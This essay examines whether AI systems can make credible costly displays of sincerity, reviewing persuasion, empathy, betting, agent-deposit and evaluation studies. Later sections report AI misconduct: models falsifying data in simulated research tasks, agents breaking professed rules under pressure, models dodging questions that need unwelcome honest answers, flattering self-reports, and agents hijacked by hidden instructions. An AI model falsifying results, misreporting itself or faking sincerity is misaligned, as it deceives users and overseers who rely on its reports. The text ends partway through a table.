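Visitors who heard the robot also rated the temple's credibility 0.80 points lower, and this lower rating statistically accounted for much of the fall in donations. Their opinion of the preacher didn't clearly account for any of it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that some visitors may see the robot as an instrument of the temple, like a laptop that plays a recorded sermon. Those visitors would be judging the people who chose to use the robot.

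People might also donate less to a temple with a robot because the temple looks rich or its monks look lazy. The supplement to *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* describes a small online test of this. People who read about Mindar thought Kodaiji was no wealthier and its monks no less hard-working than people who read only about the temple did. However, none of them had seen the expensive android in person.

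### What was the robot missing?

In the third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. Jackson had written it himself, but about half of the participants believed a preacher had written it, and the rest believed an AI program had. They then imagined hearing it at their own place of worship.

| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Readers who thought a preacher wrote it | Readers who thought an AI wrote it |
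|---|---|---|
| The author has a mind | 8.57 | 3.28 |
| The author is credible | 7.55 | 4.40 |
| The author is likeable | 7.65 | 4.13 |
| Reader's own religious commitment | 6.41 | 5.41 |

The researchers found no remaining difference in credibility after adjusting for how capable of thinking and feeling readers believed the author to be. They conclude that people find machines less credible because they believe machines are less capable of either.

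This may be true, but the adjustment is weak evidence for it. The researchers measured how much of a mind readers thought the author had by asking whether it could think, plan, and feel hunger and thirst. Nearly everyone knows that a computer program doesn't get hungry, so the answers mostly reflect whether readers thought the author was a person or a program. Adjusting for them would remove most differences between the groups, whatever caused those differences.

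Readers also answered the two questions so similarly that the study can't separate thinking from feeling. The distinction matters for Henrich's theory because a machine that could think but not feel might hold sincere beliefs but have nothing to sacrifice for them.

None of the three studies varied what a preacher had given up. The credibility questions covered whether the preacher believed his sermon and was a good religious role model, but not what he had given up for his faith. The robot, unlike the priest, had made no sacrifices, but it was also new and strange, and the AI author in the third study was less likeable. To isolate the effect of sacrifice, researchers would need to add a human preacher who lives in comfort. The missing sacrifice would be a good explanation for the robot's lower credibility if visitors found this preacher about as unconvincing as the robot, but not if they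 trusted him nearly as much as a priest who keeps strict vows.

### Persuasion without sacrifice

AI systems can be very persuasive without giving anything up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems compete with people to change others' opinions on ten British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinions, compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

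| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have won by giving more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, for both people and machines. The AI systems also used fewer emphatic words than people, so they probably didn't win by sounding more sincere.

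In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3p. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

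This seems to contradict the temple studies, in which people gave less after listening to a machine, but the settings differed in two ways. Visitors to the temples could see that the preacher was a robot, while Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI. The temple had also chosen to use the robot and would receive the donations, whereas Save the Children had no visible part in the conversation.

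The human persuaders had hardly any chance to give a credibility-enhancing display either. A canvasser can type in a chat window that he donates £10 a month himself, but he could type that just as easily if it were false. The experiment shows that a persuader can succeed in a short conversation without a display, but not whether a display would have helped.

### Does it matter that people know it is a machine?

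In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot argue with each participant against a conspiracy theory that person believed, using evidence chosen to answer the person's own reasons. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reports that belief fell by 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it persuaded them even though it had nothing to lose.

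People persuaded by a machine might have believed a human even more, or they might have trusted the machine because it seemed impartial. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. All of them talked to the same AI model, but some thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Their confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and their confidence in other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. The drops did not differ significantly between the two groups.

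The word "expert" doesn't necessarily mean a human. In their final comments, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI, but the comparison may still have missed a modest effect.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for theories about Covid. Confidence in the theory fell clearly less among people who knew they were talking to an AI (about 7 points) than among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker (about 13 points). The researchers had expected the AI label to help, since people might feel less defensive with a machine.

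The real difference may be smaller. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human-label group. If suspicious people are harder to persuade, removing them from only one group makes the human label look more effective. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, the average for the whole human-label group would have been about 9 points rather than 13.

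Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiments and pay more attention to who is speaking when their health is at stake. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of his advantage. But participants gave the ratings after the conversation, so some may have rated him as neutral because he had convinced them.

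*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) avoided this problem by using warnings before the conversation to change how neutral the AI seemed. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most economists reject, for example that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. ChatGPT then tried to correct that belief. The strongest warning described ChatGPT as biased against the participant's own party and showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side.

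On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest one, which reduced the effect by 28%. A message that AI systems have biases which developers try to correct, with no mention of a party, reduced it significantly less. So people became harder to persuade mainly when they thought the machine was on the other political side. They wrote more and argued back rather than ignoring it.

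### Comfort from a machine

A message of sympathy usually contains little that anyone could check. When a friend writes that she is sorry your father has died, you already know the facts, and the message matters because it shows that she cares.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 participants on how people value empathic messages they believe come from a human or an AI. According to Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), participants found a response more supportive and caring if they thought a human had written it, even when an AI had. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some participants would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. Participants also felt less positive about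 a supposedly human message if they suspected the writer had used AI.

One explanation is that AI writing seems to take less effort. As with job applications, a letter that a friend spent an evening writing is better evidence that she cares than one an AI wrote in seconds.

But effort can't be the whole explanation. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between accurately labeled replies from humans and from an AI. People preferred to hear from a human, but when they did choose the AI, they rated its replies as better and as showing more effort. If people only wanted the reply that took the most effort, they should have chosen the AI more often.

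The result is easier to understand if "effort" can mean either how thorough a reply looks or how much the writer gave up to write it. A rating of effort doesn't distinguish between the two. A long, detailed reply looks effortful whoever wrote it, and in the first two studies the human replies came from research assistants who had each written 40 of them. Such a reply is evidence of care only if the writer gave something up to write it. Or people may just like hearing from another person, without treating the reply as evidence of anything.

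Better wording can at least partly make up for the AI label. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people felt more heard after reading AI replies than human ones, but less heard if they believed that an AI had replied. When the replies were labeled accurately, people felt equally heard by both, so the label reduced feeling heard by about as much as the AI's wording increased it.

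### Do facts need less trust than vows?

These findings would fit together if people needed to trust the speaker more for some messages than for others. A listener can judge an argument or a cited fact without knowing whether the speaker is sincere, but must rely mostly on the speaker's sincerity when the speaker makes a vow, offers comfort or teaches that a god exists. If this is right, people should find an AI convincing when it debates but not when it does the work of a priest.

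The conspiracy experiment by Boissin and colleagues supports this, since the label made no clear difference in a conversation about evidence. The results for sympathy and sermons also support it, since people thought less of the same words when they attributed them to a machine.

The experiment on Covid theories doesn't fit the idea that people need far less trust to accept facts than doctrine. The conversation was about evidence, but the AI label still reduced its effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Attributing the sermon to an AI reduced religious commitment by about 0.39 standard deviations. If the idea were right, the gap between these results should probably be wider, although the comparison is rough because the two studies measured such different things.

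Another difficulty is that people seldom check facts, even when they could. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. So participants were trusting their partner after all, perhaps without noticing.

A better explanation may be that although a chatbot gives nothing up by talking, it has no obvious motive to mislead, since it gains nothing by lying about rent control. When DiGiuseppe and Robison gave people a reason to suspect the chatbot, the same kind of argument persuaded them less. For factual claims, then, whether a speaker has a motive to deceive may matter more than whether they have sacrificed anything.

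This can't explain the robot preachers, because visitors are unlikely to suspect Mindar of wanting to deceive them about the Heart Sutra, though they may doubt that it believes anything. A chatbot that doesn't believe what it says can still pass on good evidence about vaccines, just as an encyclopaedia can. But there is little evidence to pass on about the nature of a god, so a preacher's conviction is much of what he has to offer. Comfort also loses much of its meaning if nobody cares, as does a promise that nobody intends to keep.

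An experiment could test these explanations by varying the kind of message and what the speaker stands to lose. Each participant would chat with a partner described as either a human or an AI. The partner would make a factual claim with a source the participant can open, make the same claim without a source, or promise to do something the following week. In half the conversations, the partner would forfeit £100 if the claim proved false or the promise was broken. The AI's developer would have to put up its money, unless an AI can have something of its own to lose.

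If distrust depends on the kind of message, the AI label should make little difference to the claim with a source, more to the claim without one and most to the promise. If people distrust machines because they give nothing up, a human with no stake should do hardly better than an AI with no stake, and adding a stake should help both. If the reason is instead that machines lack minds, the human should do better even without a stake, and the developer's £100 would help only as evidence of what the developer expects.

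The researchers should also ask participants what they think the partner believes or intends, as in the experiment with the overheard solar ambassador. The forfeited money should go to someone other than the participant, because a participant who would receive the £100 could sensibly accept a promise that he expects the speaker to break.

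## Can an AI system have anything to lose?

When a man eats a blue mushroom to show that it is safe, several facts about him make the act convincing. He has a belief about the mushroom, which might differ from what he says. He values his life and expects to lose it if the mushroom is poisonous, and no one else can die in his place. Nobody has trained him to eat whatever he praises.

To give a credibility-enhancing display of its own, an AI system would need a belief or aim distinct from its output, something it values, and a loss that follows if its claim is false. It would also have to last long enough to bear the loss, and its act couldn't simply be a product of training. There is some evidence that language models have states resembling beliefs and preferences. It is harder to see who would bear the loss, or how an onlooker could tell a display from a trained habit.

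### Is there a belief behind the words?

A station loudspeaker that plays "mind the gap" can't lie, because it has no internal state that could conflict with the message. A language model might be able to lie if it can represent a statement as false and still make it.

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) describes a study in which Marks and Tegmark found a pattern in two language models' internal calculations that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered this pattern, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The pattern therefore influences the answer but is separate from it, so a model could give an answer that doesn't match the pattern. Philosophers disagree about whether such patterns are beliefs. But a credibility-enhancing display doesn't need a full human belief, only an internal state that would make the system act differently if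 it represented its claim as false.

A promise also requires an aim. Williams and Bayne also cite research that found internal patterns that seem to set a task, such as translating English into Spanish. Researchers could start or interrupt the task by altering these patterns. These patterns are a little like intentions, but a system that promises to keep a secret next month needs an aim that lasts until then.

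### Can anyone punish a chatbot?

Some philosophers think chatbots can't be sincere or insincere because they don't assert anything. To assert something is to put it forward as true, which is different from writing it in a story or saying it to test a microphone.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a speaker can make assertions only if its statements have the function of describing the world and its listeners can sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text does not meet the first condition. A model further trained to give correct answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that nobody can sanction such a model.

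As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, listeners can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility, the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and training by reward may make a chatbot sensitive to their judgements. However, Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They suggest that a chatbot would probably have to be conscious or care about something for the loss to be bad for it.

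They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and their complaints lead to corrections, but it would be odd to say that they have punished it. If a chatbot is like this thermometer, its promise to keep a secret is neither sincere nor a lie, and it makes no sense to ask for a display of its sincerity.

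Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today may not fully understand what she is saying, and losing credibility isn't really bad for her. But she is on her way to making assertions, so they call what she does "proto-assertion". They think chatbots do it too. Unlike the thermometer, a chatbot can defend a claim, withdraw it when someone shows it is wrong, and switch between stating facts and telling stories.

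Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on other grounds that language models can't be cooperative speakers. In his view, cooperative speakers care about getting things right for each other, which is a kind of respect, and we owe respect to those who respect us. He thinks we don't owe language models this respect, so they must not be showing it to us. Anyone who thinks a language model might care about getting things right would reject his premise that we don't owe it respect.

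Perhaps someone other than the AI system makes the assertion. Williams and Bayne discuss a case in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and he is responsible for the request she makes. A company might be responsible for its chatbot's statements in the same way. Williams and Bayne object that in most conversations with a chatbot, no particular person vouches for what it says. The idea is more plausible when an organisation endorses everything its system writes, such as when a police department uses AI to issue traffic fines.

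Butlin and Viebahn are probably right that people can't blame a chatbot the way they blame a person. But being able to lie doesn't obviously depend on having a reputation to lose. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still lie to his nurse. The nurse wants to know whether anything he could lose would make him act differently. Researchers can ask the same question about a language model without first settling whether it makes assertions.

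### What will a model give up for something it likes?

In an early test, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between scoring the most points and either avoiding a penalty described as pain or gaining a reward described as pleasure (*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*). Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each had at least one test in which most of their answers gave up points once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was. All these models are now several generations old.

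The pain was only a word in the instructions, and nothing happened to a model that chose it. Language models learn from human writing, in which people accept mild pain for a prize but refuse agony. A novelist could write a character who makes the same choices without anyone being hurt. The experiment shows that some models could weigh one thing against another, but it doesn't show that either thing mattered to them.

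In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested whether models would give something up to get what they had said they liked. The researchers asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaned towards AI and creativity.

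Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room's letters were about the model's favourite topics. Those in the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks or harsh criticism. In some sessions the model could move between rooms freely. In others, after reading four letters, it had to pay to enter rooms from a budget of 200 coins. Entry cost 20 coins for the favourite room, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the remaining sessions the model earned coins for entering rooms, with 2 for the favourite room and 20 for the one with criticism. Each model completed 10 sessions under each set of rules.

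The table gives the approximate share of letters that were about the model's favourite topics. A model with no preference would score about 25%.

| | Rooms are free | Favourite room costs the most | Favourite room pays the least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 43% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 still favoured its stated interests when this cost it coins. Sonnet 4 began with a stronger preference, but nearly all of it disappeared once coins were involved.

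Even Opus 4 gave up very little. The letters it read before the charges began seem to count towards its total, and after paying to enter a room it could read every letter there without paying again. Tagliabue and Dung also point out that they never told the models what the coins were for. A person who spends half his wages on concert tickets shows that he loves music because he could have bought something else, whereas the models had nothing else to buy.

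But worthless coins still influenced the models. When entering a room earned coins, Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 in ten minutes, mostly by going in and out of the room with the criticism. People also collect worthless points in video games, so a system can pursue a number without benefiting from it.

One session looked more like a sacrifice. Opus 4 wrote that it should resist accumulating coins, called its own behaviour "hypocritical" and spent most of the remaining time in the hallway. But in another session under the same rules, it repeatedly entered the room with the criticism to collect coins, and called this a "meaningful service". Together, the two sessions suggest that Opus 4 had no settled view, though someone who saw only the first might conclude that it puts principles before money.

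Tagliabue and Dung note that Anthropic gave Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 a tool for ending abusive conversations, as part of its research on AI welfare. A model that uses the tool may be expressing a preference, but it gives up nothing obvious by doing so, which makes it hard to tell how strong the preference is.

### Do bigger bets mean better answers?

A bet is a simple way to attach a loss to a false claim. At even odds, someone who stakes *s* on a claim he thinks has probability *p* of being true expects to gain *s*(2*p* − 1). If he stakes $100 on a claim he thinks is 90% likely, he expects to gain $80. If he privately thinks it is only 10% likely, he expects to lose $80. The stake therefore costs a liar more than an honest person, provided both care about the money.

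Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had language models bet play money on other models' accuracy. Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions, and three other models predicted whether each answer was right. In half of the runs, the predicting models also bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction. They started with a million coins and were told to finish with as many as possible.

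Their predictions were 81.5% accurate with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But they were right much more often when they bet more. The last column shows each bet size's share of the correct predictions divided by its share of the wrong ones.

| Coins bet | Number of bets | Correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% | 0.6 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% | 0.7 |
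| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% | 1.8 |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% | 19 |

The ratio of 19 is uncertain because only two of the largest bets were wrong. The models could also bet more in later rounds, when they had won more coins and had learned which of the other models were weak. This probably explains part of the pattern, but it can't easily explain all of it, since even in the last round only 87% of predictions were correct.

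So the size of a bet seems to be a useful measure of a model's confidence, but not evidence that losing coins is a real loss for the model. Todasco compared betting with plain yes-or-no predictions, so asking for a percentage might have worked just as well. The models also had no reason to mislead anyone. Their bets were informative in the way that cheap talk can be when speaker and listener want the same thing.

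Researchers could test whether bets can reveal insincerity by rewarding a model for convincing a reader of an answer it has calculated to be wrong, and asking it to bet on that answer. If the coins don't matter to the model, it can bet 100,000 of them as easily as it can write "I'm certain". The models in Todasco's experiment also bet on other models' answers, whereas a user would usually want to know how much a model would stake on its own answer.

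### Who would bear the loss?

Suppose a chatbot promises to keep a secret and agrees to lose something if it breaks the promise. The loss could fall on the chatbot as it exists in the conversation where it made the promise, but that conversation may be over in ten minutes, long before anyone discovers the leak.

Another candidate is the language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They last longer, but thousands of copies may be using them at once, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. One copy might care what happens to the others, as parents care about their children, but users would need evidence that it does.

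The best candidate for an AI system with something to lose may be an agent that keeps its own name, money and record of past work from one job to the next. But if its record becomes embarrassing, its owner can abandon the agent and register a new one. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, point out that this undermines reputations, and that an owner can also spread the risk across many small identities. Human fraudsters change their names too, but the police may still find them because they keep the same body.

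Making new identities expensive would help. If an agent costs $500 to set up, abandoning it means losing at least that much. An owner can also keep the agent's name but replace its language model, and then the agent's record describes a program that is no longer in use. Hu and Rong recommend treating a major update as the start of a new probation period.

### What happens if training rewards the display?

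Suppose an AI system offers to accept a painful-sounding penalty if its advice turns out to be wrong. If a sincere system would make this offer with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.1, the diagnostic ratio is 6, so the offer is reasonably good evidence of sincerity.

Now suppose the developer trains both systems by reward, and the people who score their answers like the display. The scorers can see the display but not what caused it, so they reward both systems equally. A simple model of this multiplies the odds of the display by the same factor in each system.

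| Training multiplies the odds by | Sincere system gives the display | Insincere system gives the display | Diagnostic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 1.01 |

With enough training, both systems nearly always give the display, so it stops being evidence. Not giving it would now be very suspicious, but even the insincere system gives it 99% of the time. An onlooker who doesn't know about the training might still use the old ratio of 6.

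Tagliabue and Dung apply the same reasoning to what models write about their feelings. If a developer rewards a model for denying that it has feelings, its denials are not evidence that it has none, and if a developer trained it always to claim that it was suffering, those claims would not be evidence either. They add that a model can pick up such habits without direct reward, by learning from text that other trained models wrote. So even a developer that truthfully says it never rewarded a display may have accidentally trained the model to produce it.

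*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training by reward already has this effect on ordinary statements, because it rewards politeness to users regardless of whether the statements are true. For example, a model may tell a user that a meeting is at 3 pm even though it has no access to a calendar. The claim is too broad, since developers also reward correct answers to questions they can check. But scorers can't check whether a model means what it promises, so they have to judge by how sincere it seems.

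To reward the display only when it is sincere, developers would first need another way to tell whether the system was sincere, and users could then rely on that instead. But developers can reward a system for winning bets rather than for making them. If it gains by staking a lot when it is right and little when it is wrong, it will learn to stake more when it is more likely to be right, which makes its stake better evidence that a claim is true. This works for claims that someone can eventually check, such as a weather forecast, but not for a claim to care about the user.

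### Isn't upbringing a kind of training?

Parents also reward displays. A girl whose family says grace before every meal will probably say it too, whether or not she believes in God. If training makes a machine's display uninformative, upbringing should do the same to many human displays.

To some extent it does, but parents have much less control than developers. They can praise their daughter for fasting, but they can't stop her from getting hungry. Fasting is still hard for her, and if she has doubts she will be tempted to go to the kitchen at night. A developer can train a system to give a display and, in the same process, change any preference that might have made the display costly.

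If the girl still fasts at 30, when she lives alone and nobody would know if she stopped, her parents' praise is unlikely to be the main reason. A language model, however, keeps the effects of its training after the developer releases it, and it need not feel anything like hunger that would push it to act differently.

The difference between people and AI systems is therefore one of degree. A strict upbringing can make a person's display almost useless as evidence, and an AI system's display could be informative if training left some competing preference intact. But observers usually know roughly what people want and how much they mind going without it. For an AI system, they would have to learn this from the developer or from experiments.

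### How can an AI agent put down a deposit?

Engineers have begun to design systems in which AI agents risk real money. Many run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that can hold money and release it automatically when certain conditions are met. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for AI agents on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, with public registers of agents' identities, reputations and independent checks on their work. The standard went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, according to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David).

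The standard leaves the rules for deposits to other projects. One of them, AgentChain, described its rules in the *ERC-8004* discussion on an Ethereum forum:

1. **Deposit.** A client who needs a large computation locks up the payment for it. The agent that takes the job locks up a deposit of its own.
2. **Claim.** The agent returns its result, along with a record that commits it to a particular version of the calculation.
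3. **Dispute.** For a limited time, anyone who thinks the result is wrong can challenge it by risking a deposit too. The two sides repeatedly narrow down where their calculations first differ, until they disagree about a single step. This takes 11 rounds for a calculation of four billion steps.
4. **Seizure.** The system checks that step. Whoever was wrong loses their deposit, and the winner takes both deposits and the client's payment.

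This works well when a computer can repeat the work exactly. It can't settle whether an agent gave sensible medical advice or kept a secret, because there is no single step to check. People or other agents would have to judge those cases, and Hu and Rong warn that the judges could collude with one of the parties.

It also matters whose deposit is at risk. In the proposal by De Rossi and colleagues, the ones risking money can be the checkers who repeat an agent's work. Their deposits give them a reason to be honest, but the agent itself may have nothing at stake.

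Even if the agent puts down the deposit, someone else probably loses it. In the later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, every agent has an owner, who can transfer it. If the agent's money also belongs to the owner, the owner loses money when the deposit is seized. The deposit is then evidence of what the owner expects from the agent, like a guarantee that a company pays for. Hu and Rong recommend that either agents "or their principals" put up bonds in proportion to the harm they could do.

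### Does an agent have to mind losing money?

Suppose that a job pays $50 and costs an agent $20 in computing to do properly. It could also make up an answer for nothing. If it puts down a $100 deposit and has a probability *p* of being caught cheating, the average payoffs are:

honest work: 50 − 20 = 30

cheating: 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 50 − 150*p*

Honest work pays better if *p* is more than about 13%, or more than about 2% with a deposit of $1,000.

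An agent that always chooses the action that leaves it with the most money will work honestly under these conditions. It doesn't need feelings to do this, just as a chess program doesn't need fear to protect its queen. Once such an agent has calculated an answer, it will stake more money on that answer if it calculates that the answer is probably right. The size of the stake can therefore show how confident the agent is in its answer, even if losing the money doesn't hurt.

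This is the most plausible way for an AI system to give something like a credibility-enhancing display today. It depends on the agent acting to conserve its money, which isn't guaranteed. Opus 4 sometimes acted as though it had run out of coins when it had plenty, and in three of Todasco's nine betting runs, models bet slightly more than they had. If an agent can't keep track of its balance, the threat of losing money won't reliably change what it does.

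Training an agent to protect its money also differs from training it to put down deposits. If a developer trains every agent to put down a deposit, or a marketplace requires one, the deposit doesn't show which agents are honest, but it can still make cheating unprofitable. Similarly, a landlord who takes a deposit from every tenant doesn't learn which ones are careful, but does give them all a reason to avoid damaging the property.

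Deposits have less effect on mistakes. An agent that is confidently wrong will stake a lot on its answer, and losing the money won't by itself change the model that made the mistake. Hu and Rong argue that repeated penalties will encourage agents to adopt safer instructions and check their own work. That seems more likely to happen through the owner, who can rewrite the instructions or switch to a better model.

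Someone can also take control of an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or message that it reads, and the agent may then act against its own financial interest. Hu and Rong point out that deposits also fail to deter an attacker who is willing to lose the money to cause damage, and that a deposit can't prevent a single disastrous action that nobody discovers until later. They therefore recommend also limiting what an agent can do, however much money it has at stake.

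## Can an AI system's sincerity be checked without a cost?

People need costly displays because they can't read each other's minds. If the neighbours could read the man's thoughts about blue mushrooms, he wouldn't have to eat one to convince them. Likewise, whether the solar ambassador had panels himself mattered much less once people knew his private opinion.

A language model is much easier to inspect than a person. Its developer can record every number it calculates and rerun it under any conditions. If these records reliably showed whether a model's statements matched what it represented as true, they would be an index (a sign physically tied to what it indicates), and people could judge the model's sincerity without asking what it had given up. Researchers have looked for such evidence in models' behavior, the reasoning they write before answering, and their internal calculations.

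### Do models act on the values they state?

The simplest check is to compare what a system says with what it does, as Henrich's learners do. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven language models whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings that each combined a country with a topic. Separately, they showed each model two descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one rejecting it, and asked it to choose. Depending on the model, the choice contradicted the stated view in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases. For example, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power in the setting of health in Nigeria but chose the action that expressed it.

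Some of these contradictions may be due to the test. A language model wrote the descriptions, and when people from the relevant cultures checked a sample, they judged only 88% of the actions to be correct. If an action meant to express loyalty doesn't express it, a model that values loyalty can reject the action without contradicting itself.

Those models also did not have to act on their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, they strongly avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. A model that claims to value honesty does not lie by answering a different question, but it may be a less reliable source of bad news when it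 can choose what to answer.

People's choices don't always match their stated values either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. The correlation between the two was 0.32 for ten language models and 0.41 for 47 people, so the models were only slightly less consistent.

The result also depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.2 between the values that the model Llama 3.1 405B stated and those it acted on when it had to pick a side every time. When it could answer "it depends" or "equal" while stating its values, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences counted. When models could also avoid taking sides in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them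 fell to zero or below, because they made so few firm choices. A figure for how closely a model's actions match its stated values is therefore hard to interpret without the exact questions.

### Is a broken word a lie?

A priest who secretly breaks his own rules must know what he is doing. A language model might simply be bad at predicting itself.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then compared the predictions with the models' actual behaviour. When the models had only a general description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04 on average). When they could see the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But they did just as well (0.28) when asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". So a model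 that describes its own behaviour seems mostly to be describing how AI assistants behave.

The predictions were also flattering, with models giving rates of harmful behaviour for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for a generic AI agent. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used a questionnaire designed for language models rather than people and also found that the models' answers hardly matched how human raters saw their behaviour.

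A model that writes "I never give in to pressure" and then gives in may have had no contrary belief to hide. In that case, its statement was unreliable but not insincere. The difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to rely on a promise, but it matters to a developer, because a system that can't predict its own behavior needs a different fix from one that deceives.

### What do 1,000 clean runs establish?

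Because a model's account of itself is such poor evidence, researchers do better to watch what it does. They can put a model, unlike a person, in the same situation 1,000 times with no memory of earlier runs, and change one detail at a time, such as whether it would gain by breaking its promise.

One run can be misleading. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, when asked to pick an emoji to suit a tweet, gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the queries over five identical runs. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents built on three models professed a strong commitment to their rules in every run, but under pressure they then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. They made the same professions whether or not they were about to break the rules, so the professions had a diagnostic ratio of 1.

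Suppose a chatbot promises to keep a secret, and testers try and fail to extract it in 1,000 separate conversations. If the chatbot leaked the secret 0.3% of the time, the testers would have only a 5% chance of seeing no leaks. They can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3% in conversations like these. But if a million people confide in the chatbot, a rate just below 0.3% would still mean nearly 3,000 leaks.

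Failures this rare do occur. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception in AI systems. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 1,000 runs would have had an 18% chance of seeing no falsification. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so a tester would probably have seen it within a few runs.

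There is a more serious problem than rare failures. Suppose the testers think the chatbot could be one of three kinds of system:

| Kind of system | Probability before testing | Probability that it passes 1,000 tests | Probability after it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps secrets | 0.50 | 1 | 0.83 |
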